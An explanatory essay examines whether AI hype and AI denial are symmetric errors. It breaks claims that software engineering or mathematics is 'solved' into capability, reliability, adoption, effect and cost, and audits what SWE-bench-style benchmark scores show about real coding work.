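# AI hype and AI denial: whether the two errors are symmetric, and how to judge claims that software engineering or mathematics is solved

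## What do people disagree about when they call AI "here" or "hype"?

AI hype, or overclaiming, is claiming that AI can do more now than the evidence supports. AI denial, or underclaiming, is claiming that it can do less than the evidence supports. Hardly anyone applies either word to themselves, and many skeptics accused of denial would say they are being accurate.

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these programs on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that doing this well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. A plain chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent is a model that acts in many steps with tools, for example by editing files and running tests. Claude Code, which the AI company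 Anthropic released in February 2025, is an agent for programmers. Its creator, Boris Cherny, has described searching by hand for a fault that made the program use more and more memory until it crashed. A newer colleague asked Claude Code to find the same fault. It took a snapshot of the memory, wrote a small program to analyze it, found the cause and submitted a fix before Cherny did.

### The claims

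In February 2026, Cherny said on the Lenny's Podcast episode *Head of Claude Code* that "coding is largely solved", adding "at least for the kind of programming that I do". The Versolexis transcript shows how easily that qualification gets dropped. The clips at the start of the episode include only "coding is largely solved", and Cherny himself left the qualification out a few sentences later, when he said coding was "pretty much solved". He said he had not edited a line of code by hand since November and was submitting 10 to 30 sets of changes a day.

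Later that month an essay titled *AGI is Here* appeared on the forum LessWrong. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. The author listed what he would have required of AGI in 2018: that it reason about new things, make new plans, achieve goals, and be flexible enough to attempt most tasks a human can. He thought the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI plainly met every requirement except perhaps the last, since they cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, and he called them "minimum viable AGI". When a reader complained that he gave no examples, he answered that most people could see it for themselves. He later told another commenter that he was not trying to argue rigorously about what counts as AGI.

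Company leaders went further in September, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Brockman did cite ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The foundation that runs the benchmark called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

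On the other side, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he strongly expects people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". The linguist Emily Bender objects more basically to the term AI itself. In 2021, she and three co-authors popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots" for programs that string likely words together without understanding them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term AI has been marketing from the start. She writes that grouping protein folding, chess and chatbots under one name creates "the illusion of something that can learn flexibly", when each system is purpose-built.

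These statements conflict less than they seem to. Walsh could win his bet even if Astra can fill out forms and work through spreadsheets faster than any office worker, which is what Brockman was praising. Bender is right that a protein-folding program and a chatbot are separate systems, but her point is much weaker against a single language model that translates, writes software and works on mathematics.

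### What each side can get wrong

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three kinds of skeptical article. Some dismiss AI as incompetent, some call it a mere pattern-matcher and so not truly intelligent, and some say its economic impact is vastly overstated. His example is a New Yorker essay by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross", complained that it hallucinates (states falsehoods fluently), and said she had never used ChatGPT.

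Only the charge of incompetence is about what AI can do now. Mounk thinks this charge is plainly wrong, though he grants that chatbots tend to invent a quotation when asked to find a half-remembered one. His counterclaim that in most fields AI systems "now rival all but the most gifted humans" needs evidence at least as much as the charge does.

The parrot objection is about how the systems work, so someone can hold it and still accept every test result. Mounk replies that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world whatever is going on inside it. The objection becomes a claim about capability only when someone adds that a pattern-matcher must fail on truly new problems. That claim can be tested, and results in mathematics are already strong evidence against it.

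Mounk concedes most of the present facts about the economy. When he wrote, disruption of white-collar work was "conspicuous by its absence," and so were the promised productivity gains. He disagrees with the economists about what happens next.

The broadest overclaim is that AI does everything, and its breadth depends on what one means by AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current language models already qualify as AGI. According to Johnson, who reported on the work for their university, they required the flexible competence of an individual human, but not perfection or a body, and counted olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving as evidence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One can consistently think that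 today's models meet the *Nature* standard but not the charter's.

Another overclaim is that AI works unaided. Communications of the ACM's *The End of the Coder?* quotes the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who wrote in early 2026 that he could describe what he wanted, leave his computer for four hours and find the work finished "with no corrections needed". Munis (2026) reports in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'* that Cherny, who had more reason than most to agree, still checked the code because he did not think one could yet be "totally hands-off".

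Another claim is that AI has already remade the economy, or a large part of it. Cherny's podcast host quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis: "while we blinked, AI consumed all software development." The quote was based on Claude Code having written 4% of the public code changes on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored. That share is remarkable for a one-year-old product, but it is far from all software development.

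People also disagree about who deserves which label. Morris (2026), whose *VET* framework sorts public statements about AI, classifies the psychologist Gary Marcus's view as denial because Marcus holds that the current technical approach will never succeed. A commenter on Mounk's essay recommends him as "utterly realistic".

### Four questions in one

Much of the confusion comes from treating four questions as one. *Capability* is what a system can do under good conditions, with suitable prompting, tools and computing time. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds across many tasks of the same kind. *Adoption* is how widely people use it, and *effect* is what changes as a result, such as output, wages or jobs.

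Any description of what AI can do has to specify a system and a date. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best, although people assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. Someone who laughs at voice mode's mistakes and someone who pays for a coding agent may both be accurately describing what they saw.

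One of Cherny's stories shows the difference between capability and reliability. He told the journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, that an Anthropic agent had booked him eight flights and five hotels over a couple of hours. It "worked perfectly", he said, except that one hotel cost about $5,000 a night. The agent could book a complicated trip, and it got 12 of the 13 bookings right. If that were its true success rate and errors were independent, it would book a whole trip of 13 without a mistake with probability (12/13)^13, or about 35%. One trip is not enough to estimate the rate, but the arithmetic shows why an agent that is good at every step may still need somebody to check the result.

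Adoption depends on more than reliability. NPR's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, from October 2025, cites a Google survey in which nearly all software engineers used AI, while 30% trusted its answers only "a little" or "not at all". Adoption also lags behind capability. Cherny himself compares AI to the tractor, which by his account was invented in the 1890s but did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s, because early tractors were expensive, took training to use and worked for only some crops.

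Effects can lag even further. In a Danish survey that NPR also cites, software engineers estimated that AI saved them 6.5% of their time, the most of any of the 11 professions surveyed; the average was 2.5%. Those figures are old for this field, but computers showed a similar lag. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived later, once companies had reorganized their work around the machines.

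Skeptics often say both that AI does not work and that it is spreading so fast that it will do great harm. Morris is puzzled by the apparent conflict, but both claims can be true because capability, adoption and effect are separate questions. An employer can replace good staff with a bad system, in which case capability is low, adoption is high and the effect is harmful. Whether someone likes AI is also a separate question. The people who most fear that AI will end in catastrophe tend to rate its abilities very highly, so disliking AI is not the same as denying what it can do.

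Newton's interview with Cherny also shows how people can agree on the facts and still seem to be arguing. Newton raised engineers' objection to the claim that "coding is solved", which is that their work also takes judgment and taste, and agents can be quite bad at both. "The critique is totally right," Cherny replied. He said that he works on small, fairly new programs, and that the model still makes mistakes on the huge, complicated ones that some Anthropic customers have, including NASA. He also said that writing code had only ever filled about half his day.

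People in the supposed other camp describe the work in similar terms. "Our job is not to type code into a computer," Willison told NPR; it is to deliver systems that solve problems. James Ivers of Carnegie Mellon University told Communications of the ACM that "coding is often the easy part". Cherny could agree with both statements. In a remark that Willison reposted in February, he explained why Anthropic was still hiring engineers in terms they might have used, saying that somebody has to prompt the models, talk to customers and decide what to build next. The three men's expectations differ to some extent, but they disagree less about what the software can do than their headlines suggest.

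### Forecasts, and a position in the middle

Forecasts are separate from all four questions. Cherny was forecasting when he said on the podcast that within months coding would become "increasingly solved for every kind of codebase", as was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he said in January 2026 that models might do all of software engineering within six to 12 months. A forecast can be wrong even if the accompanying description of the present is accurate, and vice versa. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and his colleagues promised natural spoken conversation with machines in "a few years", and went on promising it for decades. Achieving it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. He considers current AI real, powerful and improving every month, but thinks much of what people say about it is wrong.

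"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes the best-known middle position. As Morris summarizes it, they accept that AI has made noteworthy progress and compare it to electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to spread and to raise productivity. Cherny's tractor story is consistent with their view. Morris thinks they underestimate the pace, and cites new solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and a model that found so many serious security flaws that Anthropic withheld it. Those examples are evidence of how fast capability is growing, but weaker evidence about adoption and effect, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay. The layoffs and slower junior hiring at software companies that she also mentions are more relevant to adoption and effect.

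### Why code and mathematics became the test cases

A competent person has to judge whether a model's legal advice or story is good, and two competent people may disagree. Programs, by contrast, can be run against tests, and a proof checker such as Lean can mechanically confirm that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before, if someone writes the proof in a suitable formal language. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model generated the proposed proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society cautions that a feat by a stronger, unreleased model should not be credited to Astra.

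Automatic checking also matters for training. Developers can have a model attempt a problem many times, use a program to mark the attempts, and adjust the model to make whatever led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can do this on an enormous scale. This is a large part of why models have improved so fast at code and mathematics in particular, and why the people most impressed by AI so often work in those fields. One reader commenting on *AGI is Here* objected that "their competence falls off pretty steeply in other areas."

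Even in these fields, the check covers only what somebody has written down. Software can pass all its tests and still not do what the customer needed, and Lean will accept a correct proof even if nobody wanted that theorem proved.

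## What would it mean for a field to be "solved"?

When Cherny called coding "largely solved", he used a word that has an exact meaning in the study of games. Researchers call a game solved when they know how it ends if neither player makes a mistake. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, showed by computer that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. They call a game ultra-weakly solved if people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it, weakly solved if people also have a strategy that achieves it from the starting position, and strongly solved if people know the result from every position that can arise. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions and is only weakly solved, after a project that began in 1989. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, showed that perfect play in Othello also leads to a draw.

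A program can play better than any human without having solved the game. Schaeffer's program Chinook was much stronger than all human players by 1996, 11 years before the proof that solved checkers. Chess programs also beat every human, but nobody knows whether perfect chess ends in a win or a draw, and complete tables of perfect play cover only positions with up to seven pieces. A solution also doesn't guarantee the strongest play against an opponent who makes mistakes. The checkers proof secures a draw, but it may not show how to win after the other side blunders.

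People have long used the word "solved" loosely. In 1963 Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a single game against a capable player. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, people exaggerated the result over the years until some said that checkers was solved, decades before it was.

"AI has solved coding" can't mean either perfect play or "better than every human" without further definition. Perfect play requires fixed rules and an agreed way to tell who won, but a customer may change her mind halfway through about what the program should do. A single mathematical problem can be solved, but there is no perfect play for mathematics as a whole, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no one formal system of the usual kind can capture all mathematical truth. "Better than every human" is closer to what people mean, but programmers have no agreed contest equivalent to a chess match.

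The mathematician Michael Harris described in Boston Review in June 2026 an argument that circulates among his colleagues: AlphaZero solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, and therefore AI will "solve" mathematics. He points out that the argument gives no reason to think that what is true of one game is true of the others. The first premise is also wrong, because although AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, plays Go better than people do, nobody has solved Go in the strict sense.

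### Seven blanks

A claim that AI has solved some field is too vague to test until somebody fills in at least seven blanks.

- Which tasks? "Most" depends on how one weights them. Suppose a team has 90 tasks that take an hour each and 10 that take 40 hours each. An agent that does all the short ones and none of the long ones has done 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the hours.
- At what success rate? The philosopher Toby Ord points out that useful work may require 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%: Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Models can do much longer tasks if failing half the time is acceptable.
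- With how much human help? A person may choose the problem, break it into parts, answer questions along the way or repair the result.
- At what cost? The bill has to include failed attempts and the time people spend checking.
- From how complete a specification? Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, gives the example of a request to add a button. In a large company, somebody first has to find out which team owns that part of the program, what security rules apply, and why nobody added the button before.
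- Checked by whom? The judge could be a set of tests, a proof checker, the customer or an expert, and they won't always agree.
- Compared with which humans? They could be average professionals, specialists who have worked on the same program for years, or the best in the world, with or without AI tools of their own. They also make mistakes. In the data Ord discusses, people succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half.

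Whether a field counts as solved depends partly on how much human help is allowed and how strictly results are checked. In *EULER*, Ren (2026) tested a system of cooperating AI agents on 120 recent conjectures, mostly in combinatorics, and the system settled 13. The median times experts spent preparing material, reviewing the mathematics and maintaining the system's records add up to 99 minutes per conjecture. The system often translates a problem into the language of another field and works on it there. Of 26 results that passed a check in the other field, only 16 settled the original conjecture correctly. Tests designed to catch translation errors let through 13 correct results and 3 wrong ones, and the strictest rule let through 12 correct results and no wrong ones.

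Cherny has specified part of his claim, mainly by restricting it to small, fairly new programs. He also told Platformer that he had asked a couple of hundred startup founders whether Claude Code wrote all their code. About half raised their hands, and only one person said that AI wrote none. He concluded that coding is being solved for a growing share of the code people write. The responses are good evidence of adoption, but they leave the rest of his claim unspecified. A founder could have AI write every line and still spend the whole day explaining what she wants and fixing the results.

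Specifying what "solved" means can also shrink a disagreement. Mastykarz thinks coding is close to solved if it means turning a clear specification into working software. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, agrees that producing code has become much cheaper, but objects that nobody can take responsibility for code without understanding it. He allows three exceptions where nobody needs to read the code: prototypes, software for one's own use, and cyberattacks, where the risk falls on somebody else. In all three, mistakes do little harm to whoever produced the code. The two use opposite slogans largely because Mastykarz is describing how well AI carries out a specification, while Ewerlöf wants a person who understands the code to check it.

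### Weak, middle and strong readings

Many combinations of answers are possible, but three cover most of what people seem to mean.

| Reading | Software engineering | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | For some common kinds of task, given a clear specification and good tests, an agent usually writes working code for less than a programmer would charge. A person checks the result. | AI proves some new theorems that specialists wanted. People choose the problems and make sure that the proof is of the statement they meant. |
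| Middle | For most professional programming, weighted by working hours, an agent that gets the same request as an experienced programmer delivers an acceptable change at least as often, and for less money including review. | On most open problems that specialists are working on, AI finds a proof or a disproof at least as often as they do, and for less money including checking. |
| Strong | AI does the whole job as well as the best teams and without supervision, from finding out what customers need to keeping the program running for years. | AI does everything that mathematicians do as well as the best of them, including choosing worthwhile questions, building theories and helping people understand the results. |

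The weak readings require only that AI can do some of the field's work, so a few solid examples are enough to establish them. The strong readings require that it can do all of the work, so one important kind of work that AI can't do is enough to refute them. People often argue past each other for this reason, with one giving examples of what AI has done and the other giving examples of what it got wrong, when both sets can be accurate. The middle readings are harder to judge because they require a fair sample of the work and a measured human success rate.

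### How reliability compounds

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that better capability does not automatically bring better reliability, and that people therefore have to measure reliability separately. It matters most on long tasks. The calculation for Cherny's 13 bookings works for any task in which every step has to go right: with *n* independent steps that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of completing them all is *p*^*n*. With twenty steps at 98% each, that is

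0.98^20 ≈ 0.67.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time fails at about a third of twenty-step tasks. It would complete a hundred-step task 13% of the time. To complete a twenty-step task 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

Ord applies the same idea to working time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, then doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't always do two days' work. Under this assumption, the tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that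 tasks had to be four to six times shorter for models to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

The arithmetic that skeptics like also means that small improvements can matter a lot. Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99.5% raises the rate over twenty steps from 67% to 90%. More importantly, the calculation treats every mistake as fatal, but programmers make mistakes all day and fix most of them. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it completes the twenty steps 96% of the time.

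The risk of failure may also not be constant. Ord later changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. But Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish this. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. Overall success therefore falls more slowly than simple compounding predicts, even if the risk stays constant within every task. Researchers at least need to run the same tasks repeatedly to tell the two explanations apart. The compounding formula is therefore a useful warning about long tasks, but a poor way to predict exactly how often a particular agent will succeed.

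### The cost of an accepted result

Whether a success rate is good enough depends on what a failure costs. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds a tenth of the time needs ten attempts on average. The paper then compares the result with the cost of hiring a human expert.

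Somebody also has to find out which attempts succeeded. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, a study from BMW and two Munich universities, add the cost of checking each attempt. If the user keeps trying until a result passes, their formula becomes

cost of an accepted result = (cost of a run + cost of checking) / success rate.

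Suppose a run costs $5, the agent succeeds half the time, and a person would charge $400 for the same work. At a company where checking each run costs $20, perhaps because good tests do most of the checking, an accepted result costs (5 + 20) / 0.5 = $50, which saves $350. At another company, checking the same model's work costs $300, perhaps because a senior engineer has to study every line. The success rate is the same, but an accepted result now costs (5 + 300) / 0.5 = $610, which is $210 more than the person would charge.

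Making the model cheaper would hardly help the second company. Even if runs were free, it would still pay $600 per accepted result. It needs cheaper checking or a better success rate. At a 50% success rate, the AI is worthwhile only if checking costs less than $195, and with a $300 check it is worthwhile only if the success rate is above about 76%. If checking were free, a $5 run with a 2% success rate would give accepted results for $250 each. A model that fails half the time can therefore transform work that is cheap to check but be of little use where checking is expensive.

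Sturm and colleagues also allow for users who stop retrying. If the user tries once and then does the failed tasks by hand, the average cost is $225 with the $20 check and $505 with the $300 check. Giving up early limits the loss in the expensive case but doesn't turn it into a gain. Their own data also showed a loss. Assuming that a human answer cost $1 and a check cost 10 cents, they found that using a 2024 model without access to company documents to answer questions about vehicle defects cost $1.43 per answer.

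The formula is also too optimistic if retries aren't independent. A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. In the second case, retrying is pointless. The truth is probably in between. Zhao cites an analysis of tests by METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. If the agent can either always or never do each task and checking costs $20, the best policy is to try once and give the failures to a person. That costs $225 on average, far more than $50 but much less than $400.

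For Ren's 120 conjectures, the expert time needed for checking cost more than the computing: $330 per conjecture, at $200 an hour, compared with $238. The system settled only 13, so each settled conjecture cost about $5,200. It is hard to say whether that is expensive, because nobody knows what a mathematician would have charged to settle the same conjectures. Checking would be cheaper if agents could flag the results most likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* counts this ability as a separate part of reliability.

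### Does this let skeptics move the goalposts?

One can object that seven blanks give skeptics seven ways to avoid admitting they were wrong. Whenever AI meets a standard, they can demand a higher success rate, less human help or a comparison with better humans. Some people do argue like this. But enthusiasts can do the same in the other direction, by announcing that coding is solved and explaining, once somebody finds a failure, that they only meant small programs. (Cherny did state his limit when he first made the claim.)

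The criteria for calling a field solved should be set before anyone knows the result, and both sides should be held to them. Ren set three thresholds before running the experiments. The first required the full system to settle more conjectures than a simpler version, by a margin that chance was unlikely to explain. It settled 13 against 8, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.1 to 8.4 percentage points, which just included zero. The second required the system to cost at most 15% more per settled conjecture than a direct search, even at the upper end of the interval. The estimate was 12% more, but the upper end was 36%. The system met the third threshold, which concerned reducing wrong conclusions. Ren therefore reports two of the three as missed, although without the thresholds the 13 against 8 could easily have been publicized as a success.

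Understanding is a harder case. In Boston Review, Harris argues that mathematicians want to understand why things are true, and that a proof checker can't give them that. This standard was in use long before AI began proving theorems. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four color theorem in 1976, the mathematician Frank Bonsall complained that people could not gain personal understanding from an argument partly "hidden away in a box". It is therefore fair to include the standard in the strong reading, but it doesn't refute the middle one, which is about settling problems. Philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is, so anyone who relies on it should say in advance what an AI would have to do to provide it, for example write an explanation that lets specialists prove something further by themselves.

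People may also have good reasons to change a standard, such as discovering that a test measures the wrong thing. The new standard should then apply to later claims, and the verdict on the old claim should stand. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted that computers would match humans at chess within a decade. They were wrong, since IBM's Deep Blue did not defeat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Anyone who had said that computers would never match humans at chess was wrong too, even if they later decided that chess had been a poor test of intelligence.

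## What does a benchmark score show about real work?

To judge whether AI can do most of a field's work, you need a fair sample of that work, and a benchmark is the usual substitute. The best-known benchmark in software is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI stopped quoting its scores in February 2026.

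### How SWE-bench Verified works

Anyone can report a fault in an open-source project. Programmers call the report an issue and the edits that fix the fault a patch. The maintainers, who run the project, decide whether to merge the patch into the official code.

One of the 500 tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. When somebody tried to log in without giving a username, Django searched its database for the user anyway. A programmer fixed this by adding two lines that end the attempt early if the username or password is missing. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain how an episode like this becomes a test:

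1. The benchmark's creators take the project's code as it stood just before the fix, along with the text of the issue.
2. An agent gets both, but not the human patch or the tests. It searches the code, edits files and submits its own patch.
3. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other set passed before and should still pass, which guards against patches that break something else.
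4. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Its score is the percentage of tasks for which it gets credit.

The people who fixed the original bugs wrote the tests to check their own solutions, and had no reason to ask whether the tests would accept a different one. This made many tasks in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, unfair. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

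### Why a high score can mislead

The issues and fixes are public, so models may have been trained on them, a problem researchers call contamination. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django fix from a fragment of the issue. That fix is short enough to guess, but Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another task word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task given only its ID. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on tasks they had seen, though it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

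Bad patches can also pass the tests. SWE-bench Verified runs only some of each project's tests, and Brand and Denain cite researchers who ran all the tests and found that some patches that had passed broke other things.

Even if every answer were graded correctly, the score would cover only a narrow kind of work. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, nearly half come from Django alone, and engineers estimated that around 90% would take an experienced programmer less than an hour. Fixes in the largest group, estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour, change 14 lines on average. A task needs a clear description and ready-made tests to get into the benchmark, and small, isolated faults are most likely to have both. The agent never has to find out what somebody wants or build on code it wrote earlier. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend a program repeatedly and finds that quality problems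 accumulate.

Agents may also do worse on code that isn't public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on code licensed from private businesses, and the best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of the tasks. The benchmark had only ten tasks, too few to show how much of the difficulty came from the code being private.

Scores also depend on how many attempts count. Some setups have a model write several patches and submit the most promising one, which costs more and can produce a higher score than a user who asks once would see. Snorkel AI (2026) suggests how much selection can matter. On its Senior SWE-Bench, three leading models each solved 33 tasks to a good standard, or 34.7%, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three. Together they solved 55 different tasks, or about 58%. A company using all three models would reach 58% only if it could tell which patch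 to trust, and in real work it would not have the benchmark's hidden tests to check them.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

In March 2026, METR published the most direct check of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the hidden tests. It asked four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 AI patches much as they normally would. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

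METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. That matters because code reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it, even when the human and AI versions had both passed the automatic checks. For changes that only reorganize code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

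Maintainers also disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%.

On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. Without the adjustment, the gap is about 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A simple 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the 50% in the example could be from 42% to 62%.

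Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the fault, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they rejected many more of Opus 4's failed patches only for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

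METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and revises the patch. Better prompting might also have solved many of the quality problems. The study favored the models in other ways. For example, METR told the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked proper tests, which they would normally require. The maintainers' scores also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at their release are counted.

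Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026, so the finding about half of passing patches applies to models that are now at least a year old. The closest successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require before merging a patch. Tests and an AI judge then apply those criteria. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores aren't comparable with METR's, because the tasks are different and much harder, and maintainers set the criteria in advance instead of reading each patch.

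One of the tasks shows that a patch can produce the right output and still be unacceptable. The agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, but the patch failed because any later change to the function would affect only the first line.

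A merge doesn't prove that a patch succeeded either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged AI patches that were meant to make programs faster. By the study's criterion, 18 did so, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

### Why a low score can mislead

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A skeptic could have taken this as a sign that the models were reaching their limits. To find out whether the test was at fault, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one.

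They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. For example, the tests for one task look for a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the issue didn't describe. One issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check the fixes for three.

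The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, which were only those the model had trouble with, not of the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks found to be flawed are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Other estimates are lower. Brand and Denain put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and they found wrongly rejected patches on only 1 of 27 tasks, although METR hadn't chosen those tasks at random.

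The 82 tasks can't all be impossible, because then no model could score above about 84%, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on September 1. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's programmers would have wanted, or they may have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced a setting that the tests required but the issue didn't ask for. The slowdown at 80% was therefore poor evidence that models had stopped improving, and the later rise to 97% doesn't reliably measure how much better they became.

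In February, OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of this benchmark too. In one review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. In another, engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

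These faults can both lower and raise scores. Some tests reject correct patches, but for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would accept an incomplete patch. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed. If only 482 tasks are sound, as the engineers' count implies, at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. OpenAI sells coding models and so has a stake in how people judge them, but it published examples from the first audit that anyone can check.

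A model can also score badly because of weak elicitation, when testers' prompts, tools or effort don't bring out what it can do. Agents need software, often called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model search files and make edits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% in Brand and Denain's setup, where some models had trouble calling the tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different setup. Testers often give every model the same instructions to make a comparison fair, but this can underestimate all of the models. Willison pointed out in February that the SWE-bench leaderboard did this, and so left out any benefit from better harnesses or prompts.

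### Saturation and the cost of harder tests

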